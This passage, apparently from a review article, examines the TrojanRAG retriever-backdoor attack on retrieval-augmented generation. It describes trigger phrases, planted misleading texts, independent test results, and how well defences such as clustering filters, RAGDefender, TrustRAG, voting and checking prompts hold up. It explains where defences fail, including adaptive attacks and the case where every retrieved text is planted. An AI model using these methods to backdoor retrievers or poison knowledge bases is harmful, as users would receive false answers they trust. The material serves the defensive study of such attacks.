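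In the rare-token scenario, Cheng and colleagues inserted the trigger three times into the planted texts as well as the queries. Because both contain "cf cf cf", even a retriever that hasn't been backdoored might favour the planted texts when the trigger is present, which makes the missing test more important.

### An independent test

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared TrojanRAG with PoisonedRAG in *DisarmRAG*, a paper promoting their own attack. That attack edits a retriever so that a chosen question brings up a planted instruction for the language model to rely only on the texts it receives. The comparison used 100 questions from Natural Questions, the retriever Contriever and the language model GPT-4o mini, with five retrieved texts per question. The system prompt asked the model to check whether the texts seemed trustworthy and to draw on real-world knowledge where necessary.

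The TrojanRAG paper measures retrieval of the misleading texts by F1, which combines the share of retrieved texts that are misleading with the share of misleading texts that are retrieved.

| Attack | F1 for misleading texts (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96 | 38.67 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 100 | 48.33 |
| TrojanRAG, rare tokens | 100 | 41 |
| TrojanRAG, ordinary phrases | 100 | 42 |
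| TrojanRAG fetching an instruction, rare tokens | 67.8 | 62 |
| TrojanRAG fetching an instruction, ordinary phrases | 71.4 | 65 |
| DisarmRAG | 78 | 94 |

TrojanRAG's retrieval was perfect, in that all five texts that reached GPT-4o mini were planted, but the attack still failed on 58 or 59 per cent of questions. Since better retrieval could not have helped, the model must have relied on what it learned in training, or at least rejected the planted texts.

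The backdoor also had little room to improve on PoisonedRAG, whose black-box version reached 96 per cent F1 with an unmodified retriever. Dai and colleagues built TrojanRAG's misleading texts as PoisonedRAG does, starting each with the target question, which makes them easy for the retriever to find. They would probably rank high even without the question. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) deleted it from the passages that PoisonedRAG's developers released, and the retriever still returned 93 per cent of them for their target questions.

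White-box PoisonedRAG scored six or seven points higher than TrojanRAG, but with 100 questions the standard error on each rate is about five points. The safest reading is that the three attacks did about equally well and training the retriever brought no clear gain in this setting. Training the retriever might still make the attack harder to notice, but Dai and colleagues did not test whether TrojanRAG still produced false answers without the trigger.

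The backdoor was more useful when Dai and colleagues trained it to fetch the instruction to trust the supplied texts instead of the misleading texts themselves. Success rose to 62 per cent with rare tokens and 65 per cent with ordinary phrases. An untouched retriever would have no reason to return that instruction for a question about who sang a song, whereas most of the misleading texts came up anyway because they resembled the question. Training on both at once failed because the misleading texts took all five places and the instruction never appeared. Dai and colleagues think the misleading texts are easier to learn because they are already close to the query.

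DisarmRAG's 94 per cent is not quite comparable with TrojanRAG's results, because Dai and colleagues edited the retriever separately for each question, whereas a TrojanRAG trigger is supposed to work for many questions in one retriever. When they edited a single retriever for 25 questions, DisarmRAG's success rate fell to 78 per cent, still well above TrojanRAG's best result.

### Why 90 per cent and 41 per cent are not directly comparable

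The two papers used different retrievers, language models and planted texts. The request to verify the texts probably accounts for much of the gap between their results, since similar prompts also weakened PoisonedRAG. The 41 per cent figure therefore does not establish TrojanRAG's true success rate or show that the original paper exaggerated it.

They also counted successes differently. Suppose a model answers that one passage names Jordan, but the singers were really Liz Callaway and Gene Miller. Under EMR, this is a success for the attacker because "Jordan" appears. Dai and colleagues count it as a failure because they require the attacker's answer to appear and the correct one to be absent. Their rate therefore can't exceed EMR on the same outputs, and the difference should be largest when a prompt encourages the model to discuss and correct its sources. One research question in *Prevented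 is Not Protected* (2026) is how the success criterion affects conclusions about RAG defences. Nobody has published EMR for Dai and colleagues' outputs, so it's unknown how much of the gap comes from the counting.

### Clean retrieval outside the training data

Dai and colleagues also measured how TrojanRAG's training affected ordinary searches, using Recall@100, the share of relevant passages that appear among the first 100 results. After training on Natural Questions, recall on that dataset rose from 77.32 to 79.60 per cent. It fell from 70.64 to 63.18 per cent on HotpotQA and from 67.12 to 60.12 per cent on MS MARCO. The ranking of the relevant passages also improved on Natural Questions and got worse on the other two.

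The original tests could easily miss a drop in the retriever's performance on clean queries. Cheng and colleagues prepared poisoned queries and a knowledge base for each dataset and measured clean performance on queries from that same dataset, where extra training helps most. They also scored the language model's final answers, which can be correct even when the retriever does worse, because the model may have learned those answers in its own training.

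Dai and colleagues argue that the losses distinguish the poisoned retriever from a clean one. This is true if the owner has the original Contriever and tests both on several subjects. But specialised training can make a retriever worse elsewhere even without a backdoor, and Dai and colleagues report no control in which Contriever was trained only on clean Natural Questions data. An owner who downloaded a retriever advertised as tuned for one field might expect some loss in others and not suspect a backdoor.

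There appears to be no other published independent test of TrojanRAG. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and don't list TrojanRAG in any of them, although two of the evaluations cover 13 and 15 attacks that they don't itemise. Most of the 21 use PoisonedRAG or texts modelled on it. Kumar and Sahaym's own experiments exclude tampering with the retriever's parameters. TrojanRAG also takes more work to reproduce than an attack that needs only a file of planted texts, because it requires a specially trained retriever.

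## Which defences work against it?

Cheng and colleagues suggest three defences but test none of them. An owner could search a downloaded knowledge base for unusual clusters of vectors before connecting a language model to it. The system could take a majority vote across several sources, or it could check whether the retrieved texts are true and harmless before answering from them. Other researchers have built defences of all three kinds, but have tested most of them on knowledge-base poisoning. A defence that works against poisoning alone may fail when the attacker has also trained the retriever.

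### Replacing the components

The owner of a RAG system can disrupt TrojanRAG by replacing the retriever, the knowledge base or both. The likely effects below are inferences from how the attack works, not measured results.

An owner who replaces only the retriever has to re-encode the whole knowledge base, because vectors from different retrievers aren't comparable. The trigger then loses its trained effect, but the planted texts remain. A clean retriever may return them to more people than before, because the attacker had trained the old one to prefer genuine passages when the trigger was absent. Questions without the trigger might then get false answers for the first time, which would harm users but also alert the owner.

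Replacing only the knowledge base stops the false answers but leaves the backdoor in place. A user who begins a question with "Can you tell me" might therefore get irrelevant passages and a worse answer.

Replacing both components should end the attack, provided the new ones come from a different supplier. Scanning the downloaded files for malicious code is no substitute, because a backdoored retriever contains no such code, only parameters that produce the wrong vectors. Dai and colleagues point out that safeguards such as safetensors, a file format for model parameters, guard mainly against hidden programs.

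### Inspecting the retriever

An owner who wants to keep the retriever can compare it with a trusted version of the same model on several unfamiliar datasets. This might have revealed the losses that TrojanRAG caused in the independent test, although fine-tuning without a backdoor can cause similar losses. The comparison would also miss more precise attacks. When Dai and colleagues edited a retriever to attack a single question, recall fell by at most 1.13 points on the three datasets they report in detail. Attacking 25 questions at once lowered recall by 3.25 to 3.61 points.

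Other methods use the suspect model's vectors to look for planted samples. Activation clustering sorts the vectors into groups to try to separate planted samples from clean ones. Spectral signatures, a method based on singular value decomposition, flags samples that lie unusually far from the rest. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* tested both on attacks that resemble TrojanRAG. In these attacks, an ordinary word in the query, such as "file", makes a backdoored retriever favour planted code with security flaws. The study also tested KillBadCode, which looks for tokens that are unusual in code. The table gives the share of planted snippets that each method flagged, across three target words.

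| Detector | Two older attacks | The study's new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 61–95% | 55–75% |
| Spectral signatures | 2–15% | 0% |
| KillBadCode | 69–100% | 55–70% |

Activation clustering looks fairly good, but the study doesn't report how many clean snippets it flagged. Without that number, its detection rate is hard to judge, because a detector that flagged half the collection at random would catch about half the planted snippets. KillBadCode, for example, never identified the new attack's triggers. It caught planted snippets only because they happened to contain tokens that it also flagged in a clean knowledge base.

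The older attacks also needed more planted snippets to match the new one's success, which gave the detectors more to find. With only 10 planted snippets, about 0.05 per cent of the collection, all the attacks went practically undetected. The study didn't test TrojanRAG, whose planted texts might be easier to find because they make up a larger share of the collection. Xu and colleagues found that an attacker can weaken the signals these detectors rely on.

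The texts planted by TrojanRAG's rare-token version also contain the trigger, so a simple text search for repeated meaningless tokens should find them. This wouldn't help against triggers made of everyday phrases.

### Rewording the query

The trigger has no effect unless it reaches the retriever. A system that rewrites queries before searching would probably drop "cf cf cf" as a typing error, and it might drop "Can you tell me" as well.

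Zhang and colleagues tested paraphrasing in their 2025 benchmark of knowledge-base poisoning. They used AgentPoison's trigger to make the system refuse to answer, and paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 99 to 48 per cent. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which has no trigger for paraphrasing to remove, succeeded 62 per cent of the time with or without it.

TrojanRAG probably falls somewhere between these two. Rewording the question could remove the trigger, but the planted texts would still resemble the question. Rewording might also replace one effective opening with another, since unfamiliar triggers can work too.

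### Filtering the retrieved texts

Several defences act after the search and before the language model answers. Two of them rely on the similarity between texts written to support the same false answer. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) measured this similarity on MS MARCO as the cosine of the angle between the passages' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It averaged 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among clean ones.

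*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the retrieved texts into two groups with K-means, which assigns each text's vector to the nearer of two group averages. It treats a group as suspect if its vectors are very close together. It also measures how much wording the texts share, so that one planted text doesn't cause it to discard a group of clean ones. The language model then writes a passage about the question from its training alone, compares this with the remaining texts and selects which information to use.

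Across three language models and three datasets, PoisonedRAG succeeded 66 to 99 per cent of the time without a defence and 1 to 7 per cent with TrustRAG. TrustRAG's clustering stage worked best when all five retrieved texts were planted, detecting them with an F1 of 94 to 99.6 per cent, depending on the dataset and embedding model. When only one of the five was planted, F1 was 2 to 10 per cent, because a lone planted text has no near-copies to cluster with, and the later checks had to catch it. With no attack, the clustering stage discarded 12 to 33 per cent of the clean texts.

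TrojanRAG's planted texts probably cluster too, since one teacher model writes all five for a question and they support the same answer. But if they fill the top five retrieved results and the filter removes them all, the language model has to answer from its own knowledge. That may be enough for a question about a film, but not for one about a company's internal documents.

The defence by Kim and colleagues, called RAGDefender, first estimates how many of the retrieved texts are planted and then decides which ones. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

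1. It splits the texts into two clusters.
2. It picks the five most important words in the list and counts the texts that contain more than half of them.
3. If most of the texts do, it takes the size of the larger cluster as the number of planted texts. Otherwise it takes the size of the smaller one.
4. It finds the most similar pairs of texts and removes those that appear in these pairs most often and most strongly, up to the estimated number.

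Suppose the system retrieves four planted texts about "Jordan" and one true passage. RAGDefender sorts them into a cluster of four and a cluster of one. The four planted texts share most of the important words, so it estimates that four texts are planted. Four texts form six pairs, and the six most similar pairs should all be among the planted texts, so RAGDefender removes those four and keeps the true passage.

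The same procedure fails with five planted texts because each of the two clusters must contain at least one text, so the estimate can't exceed four. One planted text remains, and it is the only text the language model receives. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the system retrieves at least one clean passage. TrojanRAG can violate this assumption, as it did in the independent test, where all five retrieved texts were planted.

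RAGDefender works well when the assumption holds. On Natural Questions, with four planted passages for every clean one and Gemini as the language model, it cut attack success from 89 to 2 per cent. On MS MARCO, attackers who knew about the defence and tried to evade it succeeded between 5 and 15 per cent of the time. The filter requires no extra calls to a language model. Without an attack, it lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2 per cent and had no measurable effect on the other models' accuracy.

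Both filters can compare texts with a separate model instead of the suspect retriever, so a backdoor in the retriever need not distort the comparison. However, neither paper tested its filter against TrojanRAG. Zhou and colleagues tested theirs against PoisonedRAG and prompt injection, in which planted texts contain instructions to the language model. Kim and colleagues classify TrojanRAG as an attack on the retrieval process and limit their defence to corrupted knowledge bases.

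Dai and colleagues tested TrustRAG against DisarmRAG, their own attack, which compromises the retriever. TrustRAG initially limited the attack's success rate to 21.83 per cent, but the average rose to 71.67 per cent after they adapted the attack. PoisonedRAG's success rate against the same defence was 18 per cent. TrustRAG's low figures for planted texts therefore don't apply to an attacker who controls the retriever and prepares for the filter.

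### Voting

Voting within a single list of results can't stop an attack that fills the list. If all five texts support "Jordan", then "Jordan" wins the vote. RobustRAG has this weakness because it has the language model answer from each text separately and then combines the answers. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, PoisonedRAG still succeeded against RobustRAG 53 to 95 per cent of the time.

Voting between sources can work. Suppose a system sends the triggered question about the *Lion King* song to three independent sources, and only the first is compromised. The first returns five planted texts and answers "Jordan". The other two each return a true passage and answer "Liz Callaway and Gene Miller". With one vote per source, the correct answer wins two to one.

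The result depends on giving each source one vote, however many texts it supplies. Zhang and colleagues found that for most of their Natural Questions queries, only one of the top five texts contained the correct answer. If every text had a vote and each of the two honest sources supplied one text with the correct answer, "Jordan" would win by five to two. Merging the lists and keeping the five highest-scoring texts would be no safer, because the planted texts could again take all five places.

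The sources also need separate retrievers. If the same backdoored retriever searches all three collections, the trigger may make it retrieve irrelevant passages from the two clean ones. Neither would then yield an answer, and "Jordan" would win with the only vote. Separate retrievers wouldn't help if all three collections were copies of the same poisoned one. Cheng and colleagues' proposal to consult more sources is therefore sound only if the attacker hasn't supplied most of them. Running several independent searches also takes more computation than running one.

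### Asking the language model to check

The language model can catch false information even when every retrieved text is false. Dai and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Max, using five poisoning attacks that did not alter the retriever. One prompt asked only for a short answer, while another told the model to check the texts for false information and use real-world knowledge. They report that the second prompt reduced average attack success from 82.3 to 22.3 per cent. The 15 results for these two prompts in their main table give a somewhat smaller drop, from about 77 to 27 per cent.

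Both parts of the instruction contributed. In the same table, the attacks succeeded about 39 per cent of the time on average when the prompt included only the request for checking, and 43 per cent when it included only the request for real-world knowledge. With the full instruction, they succeeded about 20 per cent of the time on DeepSeek R1, 21 per cent on Qwen-Max and 39 per cent on GPT-4o mini.

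Unlike the filters, the checking prompt has been used against TrojanRAG itself, in the independent test. All the results of that test come from runs with such a prompt, so they don't show how much it helped. Attacks designed to overcome this kind of checking have regained high success rates.

A prompt is easy to add, but it works best where RAG is least necessary. A model can reject "Jordan" if it learned the singers' names in training. It has much less relevant knowledge when the question concerns a private document or a recent event, and an instruction to trust its own knowledge might then make it reject a true text. Cheng and colleagues similarly observe that language models rely heavily on retrieved texts for new knowledge.

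The choice of language model matters too. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on poisoned texts and found all of them vulnerable, but Claude was markedly more resistant than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a particular false answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues compares defences under the same conditions. It covers 13 attacks, including PoisonedRAG, Phantom, BadRAG and AgentPoison. The table gives the results for black-box PoisonedRAG on 100 Natural Questions queries, with GPT-4o mini as the language model.

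| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the query | 62% | 25% |
| Perplexity filter | Looks for improbable wording | 60% | 27% |
| Norm filter | Looks for vectors of unusual size | 61% | 27% |
| InstructRAG | Prompts the model to set aside unhelpful texts | 57% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | Weighs texts against the model's own knowledge | 58% | 39% |
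| RobustRAG | Combines answers from separate texts | 31% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | Combines clustering with checks by the model | 5% | 68% |

The two detection filters had almost no effect, which is understandable when the planted texts are fluent and written by a language model. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that the perplexity of planted and clean texts overlapped heavily. A language model also writes TrojanRAG's passages, so unusual wording is unlikely to expose them, except perhaps in the version with repeated rare tokens.

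TrustRAG kept the success rate of all 13 attacks to 6 per cent or less on Natural Questions, but it also made the system less accurate. Phantom never succeeded in this test even without a defence, so the drop in accuracy under that attack, from 99 per cent without a defence to 82 per cent with TrustRAG, gives a fair idea of the effect of TrustRAG itself. In Zhou and colleagues' own earlier tests, however, accuracy without an attack was at most three points lower with TrustRAG than with ordinary RAG, and often higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that combined defences offer only partial protection. That is reasonable despite the low success rates on Natural Questions, because a defence also has to leave the system able to answer the question.

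Adding correct texts to the knowledge base also helped. Five extra texts per attacked question cut black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62 to 11 per cent, and 30 cut it to 3 per cent. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AK, which is designed to make each planted text effective by itself, fell from 88 to 50 per cent with five texts and to 20 per cent with 30. But Zhang and colleagues wrote these texts for the attacked questions and began each one with the question itself. A real defender wouldn't know which questions would be attacked, so ordinary additions would probably help less.

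The benchmark did not include retriever backdoors, and adding correct texts might do little against them. Correct texts help by outranking planted ones, but TrojanRAG trains the retriever to rank the planted texts higher on triggered queries. In the earlier worked example, planted texts score 6 and true ones score 5, so adding 30 more true texts that score 5 would still leave the planted texts in the top five places.
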